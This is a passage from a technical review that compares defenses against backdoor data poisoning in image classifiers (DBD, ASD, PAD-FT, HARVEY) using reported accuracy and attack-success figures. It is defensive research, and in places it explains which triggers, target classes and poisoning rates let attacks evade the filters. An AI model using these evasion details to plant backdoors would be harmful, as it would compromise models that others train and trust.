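The first two rows contain about the same number of wrong labels, since the asymmetric noise affects only five of the ten classes. Concentrating the flips on similar classes lowers accuracy by 8 points with cross entropy and by 32 points with GCE. With q set to 0.9, GCE is nearly the same as MAE, which also does badly under this noise. An attacker who knows that the defender uses such a loss would therefore do better to flip labels between similar classes than to scatter the flips across all classes.

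GCE does far better than cross entropy under input-dependent noise, but the algorithm that generated that noise was not designed to do as much damage as possible. If an attacker picked the images with that aim, accuracy could be lower with any of the three losses.

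## Filtering with a robust loss on features learned without labels

Low loss is a sign of a trustworthy label only while the network has not learned the trigger. The decoupling-based defense (DBD) of Huang and colleagues tries to preserve that condition by keeping the labels away from most of the network until late in training. It has three stages:

1. Train the feature extractor, which is every layer except the last fully connected ones, without any labels.
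2. Freeze the feature extractor, train the last layers on all the labels with SCE, and keep the half of the samples with the smallest loss.
3. Delete the labels of the other half and fine-tune the whole network on both halves, repeating the selection after every epoch.

Stage 2 uses SCE to train only the last layers, and samples are ranked by their SCE loss from then on. The final fine-tuning uses ordinary cross entropy on the labels that remain after filtering.

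### Stage 1: features without labels

In stage 1, SimCLR makes its two altered copies of each image in a batch by random cropping, flipping, color distortion and blurring. The network turns each copy into a vector. If i and j are the two copies of one image, the loss for i is:

−log( exp(s_ij/τ) / the sum of exp(s_ik/τ) over all copies k other than i )

Here s_ij is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, and τ is a constant. This is cross entropy for picking out i's partner from 1,023 candidates, given the batch size of 512 that Huang and colleagues used. The formula does not include the attacker's label.

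Wang, Karami and colleagues (2022), in *Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning*, use a linear classifier to show why labels tie the trigger to the target class. Suppose the classifier's score for class k is w_k·x, and training gives each sample's label a lead of at least m over every other class. Let x be a cat image and Δ the change that the patch makes to its pixels. If the classifier learns both the clean image and the patched one, then:

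w_cat·x − w_ship·x ≥ m

w_ship·(x + Δ) − w_cat·(x + Δ) ≥ m

Adding the two lines gives (w_ship − w_cat)·Δ ≥ 2m. The patch has to cancel the lead for "cat" and then produce an equal lead for "ship", so the classifier must give a few pixels a very large effect. Only the false label trains it to do this. The clean and patched images are nearly identical, so Wang, Karami and colleagues expect a network trained without labels to give them similar features.

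They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 poisoned BadNets images. After training SimCLR, they compared each image's label with the most common label among its nearest neighbors in the feature space. These differed for about 97% of the poisoned images and 11% of the clean ones. The same test rejected 78% of the clean images when it used features from an autoencoder, which also learns without labels, by reconstructing its input. The features therefore have to be learned without labels and also group images by class.

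SimCLR's cropping probably protects better against some triggers than others. The BadNets trigger on CIFAR-10 is a 2×2 square. A random crop can easily remove it from one of the two copies of an image, and then the trigger doesn't help match them. The Blended trigger is a faint picture spread over the whole image, so part of it remains after any crop.

### Stage 2: training the last layers and ranking the samples

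Huang and colleagues train the last layers for 10 epochs with α = 0.1 and β = 1, the SCE weights for CIFAR-10, and use these settings for every dataset and attack.

If the frozen features did not encode the trigger at all, the attacker's labels would be mild asymmetric noise. At a 5% poisoning rate, the attacker relabels about 250 of the 5,000 images in each CIFAR-10 class. Among images with cat-like features, the label "cat" would outnumber the attacker's label "ship" by about 19 to 1, which satisfies the label-frequency condition in the noise-tolerance theorem. Even at a 20% poisoning rate, the true label would be about four times as common as the attacker's.

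In practice some trace can remain, and stage 2 trains on every poisoned label. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, consider this stage the most likely to introduce a backdoor.

The next table shows the ranking for eight images with assumed label probabilities. SCE is 0.1 × CE + RCE, with A = −4 as in the main label-noise experiments of Wang and colleagues.

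| Rank | Image | Label | p_y | CE | RCE | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ship | ship | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 2 | Frog | frog | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 3 | Cat | cat | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 4 | Truck | truck | 0.70 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 1.24 |
| 5 | Seaplane with patch | ship | 0.50 | 0.69 | 2.00 | 2.07 |
| 6 | Blurry dog | dog | 0.35 | 1.05 | 2.60 | 2.70 |
| 7 | Dog with patch | ship | 0.03 | 3.51 | 3.88 | 4.23 |
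| 8 | Cat with patch | ship | 0.014 | 4.25 | 3.94 | 4.37 |

Keeping half of the images selects the first four, which are all clean. Keeping five would add the patched seaplane, because a seaplane on water looks somewhat like a ship. The blurry dog loses its label even though the label is correct. Huang and colleagues accept discarding some correct labels because they want as few poisoned samples as possible in the kept half and do not try to identify every clean one.

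All three losses fall as p_y rises, so for a given network they rank the samples in the same order. SCE can improve the selection only by changing what the last layers learn. Huang and colleagues justify using SCE with a plot of the losses at a 20% poisoning rate, in which clean and poisoned samples lie much further apart under SCE than under cross entropy. But they rescaled each loss to run from 0 to 1, which favors SCE. If the lowest label probability in the dataset is 0.00001, the rescaled gap between the clean cat and the patched cat is 0.35 for cross entropy and 0.67 for SCE, for the same predictions. Zhao and Wressnegger attribute most of the separation in DBD to the RCE term, which is nearly at its maximum for any implausible label. A wide gap would help a defender who sets a threshold on the loss, but DBD always keeps half of the samples, so only their order affects the selection.

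### Stage 3: fine-tuning after deleting half of the labels

Stage 3 uses MixMatch, a semi-supervised method that learns from labeled and unlabeled samples together. For each unlabeled image, MixMatch averages the network's predictions over altered copies of the image and sharpens the average into a guessed label. Huang and colleagues use a temperature of 0.5, so sharpening squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one.

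The filter has deleted the label "ship" from the image of the cat with the patch. If the network gives this image the probabilities from the running example, sharpening raises "cat" from 78.0% to 97.9% and lowers "ship" from 1.4% to 0.03%. Training on this sharpened guess works against the backdoor because it pairs an image that contains the trigger with its true class.

MixMatch then blends random pairs of images, along with their labels, and minimizes:

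cross entropy on the labeled images + λ × squared error on the unlabeled images

The squared error compares the prediction with the guessed label, averages over the K classes, and cannot exceed 2/K for one image. On CIFAR-10, where λ is 15, a bad guess adds at most 3 to the loss for that image, while the cross entropy for a bad label has no upper limit. Fine-tuning lasts 190 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 80 on ImageNet, where λ is 6.

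After every epoch, DBD recomputes SCE for all the training samples and selects a new half. A clean image such as the blurry dog can regain its label once the network recognizes it. But if the network starts to learn the trigger from a few poisoned samples in the kept half, the loss on the other poisoned samples falls and DBD selects more of them next time. Wang, Karami and colleagues suggest that this is probably why DBD failed in their tests with larger numbers of poisoned images.

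### Accuracy and attack success

Huang and colleagues tested DBD on CIFAR-10 and on 30-class subsets of ImageNet and VGGFace2, a collection of face photographs. The ImageNet subset had 38,939 training images and the VGGFace2 subset had 9,051. The poisoning rate was 2.5% for the label-consistent attack and 5% for the others.

| Dataset | Attack | BA, no defense | ASR, no defense | BA, DBD | ASR, DBD |
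|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 94.92 | 100 | 92.41 | 0.96 |
| | Blended | 94.14 | 98.25 | 92.18 | 1.73 |
| | WaNet | 94.29 | 98.64 | 91.20 | 0.39 |
| | Label-consistent | 94.82 | 99.19 | 91.45 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet subset | BadNets | 80.23 | 90.49 | 80.99 | 0.26 |
| | Blended | 82.07 | 95.57 | 81.63 | 0.16 |
| | WaNet | 80.98 | 96.22 | 82.05 | 0.33 |
| VGGFace2 subset | BadNets | 91.52 | 88.14 | 89.74 | 0.17 |
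| | Blended | 93.35 | 98.94 | 93.29 | 0.09 |
| | WaNet | 91.41 | 98.75 | 89.32 | 0 |

An ASR of about 1% on CIFAR-10 is no evidence of a remaining backdoor. A network with a BA of 92.41% misclassifies 7.59% of ordinary images. If it spread these errors evenly across the nine wrong classes, it would assign 0.84% of the images from other classes to the target class even without a backdoor.

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by 2 to 3.4 points. Huang and colleagues say the drop is below 2 points for the poison-label attacks, but their results show drops of 2.5 for BadNets and 3.1 for WaNet. On the ImageNet subset, BA rises slightly in two of the three cases. That subset has only about 1,300 training images per class, so the label-free training may make up for the loss of the deleted labels.

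Two of the older defenses in the comparison also work without clean data. On CIFAR-10, the one that adds noise to the gradients lowered BA to between 44% and 53%, and the one that shrinks and pads the test images left ASRs of 10% to 86% on the poison-label attacks. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs the trigger and then trains the network to ignore it, had a higher BA than DBD on all four attacks but left WaNet with an ASR of 98.52%. It also needs clean samples, and Huang and colleagues gave it 5% of the original training set.

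Repeated runs give similar results. The models released in the defense's code repository, SCLBD's *DBD*, have an ASR of 0.88% for BadNets and 0.31% for Blended. The Blended figure is 1.4 points below the published one, so differences of that size between versions of DBD mean little. Gao and colleagues ran DBD against the same four attacks on CIFAR-10 and measured ASRs between 0% and 0.8%, although DBD failed against another attack they tested.

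### Which parts prevent the backdoor

Huang and colleagues removed or replaced components on CIFAR-10 to find out what each contributes. The table gives the ASR for each attack and the range of BA across the four attacks, all in percent.

| Version | BadNets | Blended | Label-consistent | WaNet | BA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100 | 98.25 | 99.19 | 98.64 | 94.1–94.9 |
| DBD with supervised features | 100 | 99.93 | 98.50 | 98.40 | 81.9–93.7 |
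| Label-free features, last layers trained with CE | 5.20 | 12.19 | 5.87 | 9.48 | 80.3–82.3 |
| Label-free features, last layers trained with SCE | 5.12 | 6.24 | 5.43 | 7.08 | 81.2–82.3 |
| The same, then last layers tuned on the kept half | 4.02 | 3.70 | 1.44 | 5.87 | 77.4–78.9 |
| Full DBD | 0.96 | 1.73 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 91.2–92.4 |

The second row keeps SCE, the filter and MixMatch, and changes only how the feature extractor is trained. All four attacks succeed at least 98% of the time. The filter then keeps the poisoned samples because their loss is low, and fine-tuning strengthens the backdoor.

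Most of the protection comes from the label-free features, which lower the ASR to between 5% and 12% even with cross entropy and no filter. Some of the remaining attack successes are ordinary errors, because these networks misclassify almost a fifth of all images.

Replacing cross entropy with SCE lowers the ASR from 12.19% to 6.24% for Blended and by 2.4 points for WaNet, but makes almost no difference for BadNets. This fits the idea that a trigger spread over the whole image affects the learned features more than a small patch does. When the features capture the trigger, cross entropy makes the largest updates for the attacker's improbable labels, and SCE with these weights reduces those updates. The choice of loss matters little when the features don't capture the trigger, because the last layers then have nothing to connect with the target label.

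These two rows describe the network at the end of stage 2, so they do not show whether full DBD would do worse with cross entropy. Stage 3 might remove the difference. Huang and colleagues replaced SCE with GCE and with APL in the full pipeline, and the results hardly changed.

Tuning the last layers on only the kept half lowers the ASR slightly, but it also lowers BA by more than two points because it discards half of the images. Stage 3 uses the discarded images without their labels and also updates the feature extractor. Together these changes raise BA by 13 to 14 points, but the ablation does not measure their effects separately.

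### How clean the kept half is

Huang and colleagues counted the poisoned samples that passed the filter after stage 2 on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Poisoned samples in the training set | Among the 25,000 kept |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2,500 | 8 |
| Blended | 2,500 | 6 |
| WaNet | 2,500 | 38 |
| Label-consistent | 1,250 | 13 |

A random half would contain 1,250 poisoned samples for each of the first three attacks and 625 for the last.

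These counts overstate how well the loss detects poisoned images. Huang and colleagues also examined the images that carry the target label, which was class 3 (cats) in all their CIFAR-10 experiments. Under BadNets, about 70% of the 2,250 images that DBD would remove first from this class were poisoned. The remaining poisoned images, more than 900, had a lower loss than some of the clean cats, yet only eight of them were in the half that DBD kept.

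This is probably because the filter ranks all ten classes together. Cat is one of the hardest classes in CIFAR-10, so images labeled "cat" tend to have a high loss whether or not they are poisoned, and few of them fall in the half of the dataset with the lowest loss. Gao and colleagues rank all classes together in part of their defense to avoid selecting poisoned samples from the target class. An attacker who chose an easier target class might get more poisoned samples past the filter.

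How much damage the remaining poisoned samples do depends on the training that follows. Wang, Karami and colleagues removed all but 32 of 1,000 BadNets samples, then trained a new classifier on the remaining data with all its labels. The ASR was still 68.9%, and it fell only when they also relabeled suspicious images with the class of their neighbors. DBD had 38 WaNet samples in its kept half after stage 2 and finished with an ASR of 0.39%. The attacks differ, so the comparison is loose, but DBD has two advantages over training a new classifier. It starts from features that the trigger barely affects, and it trains on thousands of triggered images with guessed labels that are mostly correct.

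Older filters leave far more poisoned samples in the data. Spectral Signatures, which looks for unusual activations inside a network trained on the poisoned labels, left 1,186 BadNets samples among 35,000 images at its stricter setting, and a network trained on those images had an ASR of 99.99%. Activation Clustering, which groups samples by their activations, removed every BadNets and Blended sample, but BA fell to 85.90% for BadNets and 77.17% for Blended. The filter did not stop WaNet or the label-consistent attack.

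### Clean-label attacks

Surprisingly few label-consistent samples are in the kept half, given that their labels are correct. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the perturbation that makes these images hard to recognize. They argue that, to a network, the perturbed images resemble images from various other classes, so label-free training scatters them across the feature space. A correctly labeled image could then look mislabeled and receive a high loss.

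The counts only partly support this. Poisoned images make up 25% of the target class in this attack. They were 43% of the first 375 images that DBD would remove from that class, and 33% of the first 2,250. The perturbation evidently raises the loss, but not by enough to remove 99% of the poisoned images on its own. Most of the other removals probably happen because cats in general rank low.

The account also does not fit well with another finding in "Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process". The paper's plots of the feature space show label-consistent samples close to images of their true class, which here is the target class. If most of these samples were that close, the filter would be unlikely to reject them.

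The defense does not depend on how this is resolved. In the ablation, label-free features with SCE reduced the ASR of the label-consistent attack from 99.19% to 5.43% before any filtering. A network that can recognize the perturbed images, or that has no usable feature for the trigger, gains little from associating the trigger with the label. DBD also worked at a lower poisoning rate of 0.6%, with an ASR of 0.46% for a weaker perturbation and 0.15% for a stronger one.

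### Filtering rate, poisoning rate and other settings

The filtering rate is the most important setting for a defender. Huang and colleagues varied it on CIFAR-10. BA stayed fairly high even when they kept only 30% of the labels, and ASR stayed near zero at every rate they tried. They warn that a very high filtering rate can readmit poisoned samples and recreate the backdoor during fine-tuning.

The number of clean samples limits how much of the dataset a defender can safely keep. If an attacker has poisoned 20% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, 40,000 are clean, so a defender who keeps 90% of the dataset must keep at least 5,000 poisoned images, however good the ranking. Keeping half leaves room for error at any plausible poisoning rate. In the DBD paper's own tests, the method prevented the backdoor at poisoning rates up to 20%, a better result than Wang, Karami and colleagues obtained.

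The form of the trigger made little difference. When BadNets squares varied in size from 1×1 to 4×4 pixels and were placed in five positions, the ASR stayed between 0.51% and 1.41%. The ASR was 0.4% for an attack that draws its triggers from a distribution instead of repeating a single pattern. DBD also prevented the backdoor when the attacker designed the trigger with knowledge of the defense.

The defense also worked when MoCo-V2 or BYOL, two other self-supervised methods, replaced SimCLR. Across the four attacks, the ASR was between 0.17% and 1.30% and the BA between 90.09% and 93.01%.

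### Cost

Most of the computing time goes into learning features without labels. Huang and colleagues estimate that SimCLR takes about four times as long as supervised training, stage 2 about 60% as long and MixMatch about twice as long. They shortened SimCLR from 1,000 epochs to 100, because keeping the trigger out of the features matters more for the defense than getting the best possible features. If their ratios apply per epoch, all of DBD takes about four times as long as the 200 epochs of ordinary training on CIFAR-10.

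Gao and colleagues timed the stages, in seconds:

| Dataset | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30,000 | 80 | 15,770 | 45,850 |
| ImageNet subset | 180,000 | 350 | 42,750 | 223,100 |

The totals are about 13 hours and 62 hours. Anti-backdoor learning, which Li, Koren and colleagues based on the fast drop in the loss of poisoned samples, took 3,200 seconds on CIFAR-10, but Gao and colleagues had to search for its best settings against each attack. Training the last layers with the robust loss takes 80 seconds, less than 0.2% of DBD's total on CIFAR-10.

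## Other loss-based filters and independent tests

DBD takes hours to learn features without labels, so that a low loss can then identify a clean sample. Three later defenses rank samples by the same family of losses but take much less time. The papers that introduced them also re-tested DBD, and their results range from near-complete protection to none.

### Adaptive splitting from a few clean samples

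The defense that Gao and colleagues propose, called ASD for short, relaxes the threat model slightly. The defender has ten images per class that are known to be clean. These start a clean pool, whose labels the network uses, and all the other images go into a polluted pool without their labels. MixMatch trains the whole network on both pools from the first epoch, while the defense keeps redrawing the boundary:

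1. For 60 epochs, the clean pool also takes in the images with the lowest SCE in each class, ten more per class every five epochs.
2. For the next 30 epochs, it consists of the half of the dataset with the lowest SCE, whatever the class.
3. For the last 30 epochs, the defense copies the network at each epoch and trains the copy for one epoch on all the given labels, using cross entropy. The clean pool is then the half of the samples whose SCE fell least, and the defense discards the copy.

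Step 1 deliberately grows the clean pool slowly, to only about 130 images per class after 60 epochs. When Gao and colleagues let it grow faster, many poisoned images got in and the defense failed, especially against WaNet and the label-consistent attack.

Step 3 recovers difficult clean images, which have a high loss like poisoned ones. The table illustrates this with assumed label probabilities before and after the extra epoch.

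| Image | Label | p_y before | p_y after | SCE before | SCE after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | cat | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Blurry dog | dog | 0.35 | 0.45 | 2.70 | 2.28 | 0.42 |
| Cat with patch | ship | 0.014 | 0.90 | 4.37 | 0.41 | 3.96 |

The model can learn the patch in one epoch but not the blurry dog, so step 3 restores the dog's label but not the patched cat's. The rule works only for backdoors. If someone mislabeled a cat "ship" by accident, its high loss would barely change in one epoch, so step 3 would probably restore the wrong label.

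Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, ASD averaged a BA of 93.3% and an ASR of 1.1%, in less than a quarter of DBD's running time. Without step 3, accuracy was about 80%. Gao and colleagues also added step 3 to DBD's fine-tuning stage, which cut that stage from 190 epochs to 25, with accuracy above 91% and an ASR below 4%.

The defense can fail if too many of the supposedly clean images are poisoned. With three poisoned images among the 100, it still worked against all four attacks in that test. With four, the Blended attack succeeded 99.9% of the time and the label-consistent attack 98.9%. A defender with no trusted images from the dataset can use images from another source. Starting from 100 ImageNet pictures, Gao and colleagues kept the ASR on CIFAR-10 between 2.4% and 3.5%.

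### PAD-FT: repairing a finished network

Xu, Gu and Sakurai (2024), in *PAD-FT*, use SCE to pick data for repairing a network that already has a backdoor:

1. Compute the SCE of every training sample with the backdoored network, and keep the samples with the lowest loss in each class, 2,500 in all.
2. Cap the activations in each layer, because triggers tend to produce abnormally large ones. The caps are as low as possible without changing the network's outputs much on the selected images.
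3. Retrain only the last layer on the selected images. Half of the weight in this loss is on SCE and half on a penalty for predictions that change when the image is flipped or its brightness or contrast is altered.

The first step could select poisoned images, because a network that has learned the trigger gives them a low loss. Selecting by class limits how many are selected. In the attacks tested, all the poisoned images have the same label, so at most 250 of the 2,500 selected images can be poisoned on CIFAR-10, and at most 25 on CIFAR-100. This may be one reason why the ASR was lower on CIFAR-100 (0.07% to 0.47%) than on CIFAR-10 (6.56% to 10.50%). Ordinary errors also fall on the target class more often when there are only ten classes.

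The selected images were good enough for setting the caps. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues got ASRs within about a point of those from MM-BD, an older capping method that requires clean data. The repair takes little computing time, but it lowered accuracy by 4 to 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 to 19 on CIFAR-100.

### HARVEY: learning the backdoor on purpose

Zhao and Wressnegger argue that training a network to recognize poisoned samples is easier than training one to recognize clean samples. Their defense, HARVEY, therefore trains one network to be as strongly backdoored as possible and uses it to clean the training data for a second network. HARVEY needs no trusted samples.

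1. Train a network normally for 20 epochs, and mark the half of the samples with the lowest RCE as suspect.
2. Train a new network, the reference model, in 20 rounds. Each round consists of ten epochs on suspect samples and one epoch of unlearning, which raises the loss on presumably clean samples that the model still classifies correctly. Then split the whole dataset again by RCE, and use the half of the suspects with the lowest RCE for the next round.
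3. Go through the final suspects with the reference model from the first round, and return those with a high RCE to the clean set.
4. Train the final network on the clean set alone, with ordinary cross entropy, for 100 epochs.

The threshold in step 2 is half of RCE's maximum. Since RCE is a constant times 1 − p_y, a sample is suspect whenever the reference model gives its label a probability above one half. The number of discarded samples therefore depends on the data. Step 3 is necessary because the last reference model also gives a low RCE to most clean images of the target class, and discarding all of those would leave the final network poor at recognizing that class.

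At a 10% poisoning rate, HARVEY reduced the ASR of six attacks to between 0.49% and 1.22% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 small training images in 200 classes, the ASR was at most 0.48%. Accuracy stayed within 0.8 points of an undefended network's on both datasets. Against the poison-label attacks on CIFAR-10, HARVEY discarded roughly 6,700 to 9,000 images, including nearly all of the 5,000 poisoned ones, whereas DBD always deletes 25,000 labels. The whole procedure took 0.95 hours, compared with 0.52 for ordinary training.

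HARVEY is sensitive to two of its settings, both 0.01 by default. One keeps the reference model from fitting any suspect sample too closely, and the other controls the strength of unlearning. When Zhao and Wressnegger raised the first to 0.02, the split got worse for triggers that vary from image to image. When they set the second to 0.015 or higher, either accuracy fell or the split stopped working. The choice of target class mattered little across all ten classes of CIFAR-10.

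### DBD at a 10% poisoning rate

Zhao and Wressnegger also ran DBD, with what they describe as its default settings, and found far less protection than Huang and colleagues had reported. The table compares these two tests with the one by Gao and colleagues. All three used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18.

| | Huang and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Zhao and Wressnegger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate, poison-label attacks | 5% | 5% | 10% |
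| Altered share of target class, label-consistent attack | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Target class | 3 (cat) | 3 (cat) | 0 (airplane) |
| SimCLR epochs | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| ASR, BadNets | 0.96 | 0.8 | 14.65 |
| ASR, Blended | 1.73 | 0.7 | 99.91 |
| ASR, WaNet | 0.39 | 0 | 15.27 |
| ASR, label-consistent | 0.34 | 0.1 | 100 |

The filter failed in the re-test, though training itself still worked, with BA between 87.91% and 93.31%. After the Blended attack, 11.61% of the half that DBD kept was poisoned, or about 2,900 images, whereas Huang and colleagues had counted six. A random half would have contained 10% poisoned images, so the ranking did worse than random selection. For BadNets and WaNet, the share was just under 3%.

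DBD did even worse on Tiny-ImageNet. All six attacks succeeded 100% of the time, and DBD kept more than 95% of the poisoned images in the five poison-label attacks. Training with DBD took 114 hours on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with about 3 for ordinary training, and 19.25 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.52. Most of the difference from the original time estimate comes from the 1,000 epochs of SimCLR.

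The split figures for the label-consistent attack are less trustworthy than the rest because they are identical for two different networks and imply 5,000 altered images, while the attack as described would alter 2,500.

### What could explain the gap

The triggers don't explain it. All three groups used a 2×2 square for BadNets, and both re-tests used a cartoon picture at 10% opacity for Blended and the same warping strength for WaNet.

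Longer self-supervised training gives the network more time to learn a trigger, but Gao and colleagues also trained for 1,000 epochs and still found ASRs below 1% on these four attacks. Training length may matter in other settings. On a 30-class ImageNet subset with 5% poisoning, the Blended attack succeeded 0.16% of the time in the original test and 100% of the time in Gao and colleagues' test, and the most obvious difference between the two tests is the number of epochs.

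The target class probably accounts for part of the BadNets result. DBD tends to drop images labeled "cat" whether or not they are poisoned, and airplanes are easier to classify. *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-Time Backdoor Defense* (Chen, Wu and Zhou, 2024) also used class 0 (airplane) but poisoned only 5% of the data. DBD's filter caught 80.67% of the BadNets images in that test, which leaves about 480 in the kept half instead of eight. But it caught 99.44% of the Blended images, so the change of target class can't by itself explain why the Blended attack went from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding.

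Zhao and Wressnegger also draw the poisoned images from all classes, so about 500 of the 5,000 are airplanes that carry the trigger and a correct label. A filter that removes images with implausible labels would probably keep these. Zhao and Wressnegger blame such images for the backdoor's return during fine-tuning.

The most obvious possible cause is the higher poisoning rate. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) varied the rate from 0.1% to 10% on CIFAR-10 in *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark that runs many attacks against many defenses under one protocol. Under DBD the ASR mostly rose with the rate, which they attribute to the filter missing more poisoned samples. This is useful support, particularly since one of them also co-wrote the DBD paper and they were not promoting a rival method. But Huang and colleagues reported that DBD remained effective at rates up to 20%, so a high rate can't be sufficient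 either.

One result from the re-test is the hardest to reconcile with the others. With the same data and settings but a much smaller network (WRN-16-1), the Blended attack succeeded only 7.79% of the time. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, it succeeded 10.50% of the time with the small network and 99.98% with the ResNet-18. A larger network may have more room to encode a faint pattern that does not help it tell objects apart. I suspect the failure against Blended on CIFAR-10 requires a combination of many poisoned images, long self-supervised training and enough capacity. This is unconfirmed because none of these tests changed those conditions one at a time.

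### Tests on other datasets

The table shows the ASR, in percent, from further tests of DBD in the same papers. Xu and colleagues ran DBD with BackdoorBench's default settings.

| Dataset (classes) | Poisoning rate | Tested by | BadNets | WaNet | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 5% | Xu and colleagues | 8.86 | 4.95 | 99.96 |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 10% | Xu and colleagues | 6.83 | 9.17 | 7.32 |
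| VGGFace2 subset (30) | 5% | Gao and colleagues | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| ImageNet subset (30) | 5% | Gao and colleagues | 0.3 | 9.8 | 100 |
| GTSRB (43) | 5% | Gao and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 99.9 |
| GTSRB (43) | 10% | Zhao and Wressnegger | 0.29 | 0 | 99.98 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 5% | Xu and colleagues | 0.30 | 1.26 | 99.89 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 10% | Xu and colleagues | 91.48 | 97.19 | 99.90 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200) | 10% | Zhao and Wressnegger | 100 | 100 | 100 |

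The first row is weak evidence. BA was only 67.44% in the Blended run and 68.87% in the BadNets run, more than 20 points below what other groups reported, so something probably went wrong in training. It would also be odd for Blended to defeat DBD at 5% but fail at 10%.

Even without that row, Blended gets past DBD on five of the six datasets in the table, counting the CIFAR-10 re-test. Although Blended dates from 2017, it was also among the hardest attacks for most defenses on all four datasets in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues.

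BadNets and WaNet show a different pattern. DBD mostly stops them until there are at least 100 classes and a 10% poisoning rate, then fails completely. This is probably because the attacker's label becomes too common. Suppose the label-free features can narrow an image down only to m equally likely classes. At 10% poisoning, each of those classes accounts for 90%/m of the labels on such images, and the attacker's label accounts for 10%. Once m exceeds 9, the attacker's label is the most common, and a loss dominated by RCE pushes the prediction toward it. The poisoned images then have the lowest loss, so the filter keeps them. At 5% poisoning, m has to exceed 19. With ten classes, m can hardly get high enough at either rate. None of the papers tests this explanation, but it fits the jump on CIFAR-100, where doubling the poisoning rate took BadNets from 0.30% to 91.48%.

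Results also differ for the input-aware attack, which generates a different trigger for each image. Gao and colleagues found that it succeeded 100% of the time against DBD on CIFAR-10, and Zhao and Wressnegger found 83.23%, but Chen and colleagues, who call it "Dynamic", found only 8.48%. In Chen and colleagues' test, the filter caught only 21.48% of the poisoned images, so it is unclear what stopped the attack.

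The paper by Chen and colleagues provides less independent evidence than it seems to. Its accuracies and ASRs for DBD against BadNets, Blended and WaNet appear to be copied from the DBD paper by Huang and colleagues, since they match to the second decimal, which repeated training would almost never produce. The catch rates are not in the DBD paper and presumably come from new runs.

### Where loss-based filters fail

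Filtering out a fixed share of the dataset wastes clean data at any realistic poisoning rate. Chen and colleagues found that, averaged over seven attacks, DBD caught 70.70% of the poisoned images but also rejected 48.92% of the clean ones. ASD caught 94.74% of the poisoned images but rejected almost as many clean ones as DBD, because it also sets aside half of the dataset.

Isolating a small fixed share of the data can miss the poisoned samples entirely. Anti-backdoor learning isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss and later unlearns them. Wu and colleagues tested it against the label-consistent attack and found that all 500 isolated images were poisoned at a 10% poisoning rate, but none were at 5%. In the second case, the defense unlearned 500 clean images and left the backdoor in place.

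That result also raises doubts about any filter that treats low loss as a sign of poison, including HARVEY, because such a filter works only if the network learns the trigger early. In some runs, Wu and colleagues saw the loss fall more slowly on BadNets images than on clean ones, probably because ordinary data augmentation disrupts the small trigger patch. HARVEY uses no augmentation until the final training, which should help, but its main results are all for heavily poisoned data.

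Against clean-label attacks, DBD's filter does little better than discarding half of the data at random, which would catch 50% of the poisoned images. Chen and colleagues found that it caught 58.72% of the label-consistent images and 38.36% of those from another clean-label attack, which uses faint stripes as its trigger. The stripe attack still succeeded only 6.15% of the time after the defense, so most of the protection must have come from the label-free features, as the ablation by Huang and colleagues suggested. When the attacker alters more of the target class, as in the 10% re-test, those features may no longer be enough.

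Small networks cause a different failure, because a network has to be reasonably good at the actual task to rank samples by how plausible their labels are. With WRN-16-1 on CIFAR-10, DBD's accuracy was between 63.81% and 71.08%, about 20 points below an undefended network. HARVEY lost at most 1.5 points with the same network, because its reference model only has to learn the trigger, which takes little capacity.

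Triggers that survive self-supervised training are the most serious problem for DBD. A pattern that covers the whole image, such as the Blended trigger, remains in both of the altered copies SimCLR makes of an image, so the network can use it to match them. Triggered images can then end up close together in the feature space, and the last layers only need to connect that region to the target label. Researchers have also built attacks aimed at self-supervised learning itself.

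## How much the choice of loss matters in the filtering stage

SCE has two jobs in DBD. It trains the last layers for ten epochs, and it ranks the samples each time the filter runs. To see whether another robust loss would do as well, Huang and colleagues replaced it with GCE and with NCE+RCE, a version of APL, using the recommended settings for each. They ran all three versions on CIFAR-10 against the same four attacks and at the same poisoning rates as in their main tests. The results, in percent, were:

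| Attack | BA, SCE | BA, GCE | BA, APL | ASR, SCE | ASR, GCE | ASR, APL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 92.41 | 92.93 | 92.95 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Blended | 92.18 | 93.06 | 92.65 | 1.73 | 1.27 | 0.78 |
| WaNet | 91.20 | 92.25 | 92.24 | 0.39 | 1.51 | 1.40 |
| Label-consistent | 91.45 | 91.05 | 91.08 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that DBD is "not sensitive" to the choice of loss in the filtering stage. Across the three losses and the attacks tested, benign accuracy (BA) ranges from 91.05% to 93.06% and attack success rate (ASR) from 0.14% to 1.73%. No loss is best against every attack. Symmetric cross-entropy (SCE) has the lowest ASR for WaNet and the highest for Blended, and its BA is the lowest of the three for every attack except the label-consistent one.

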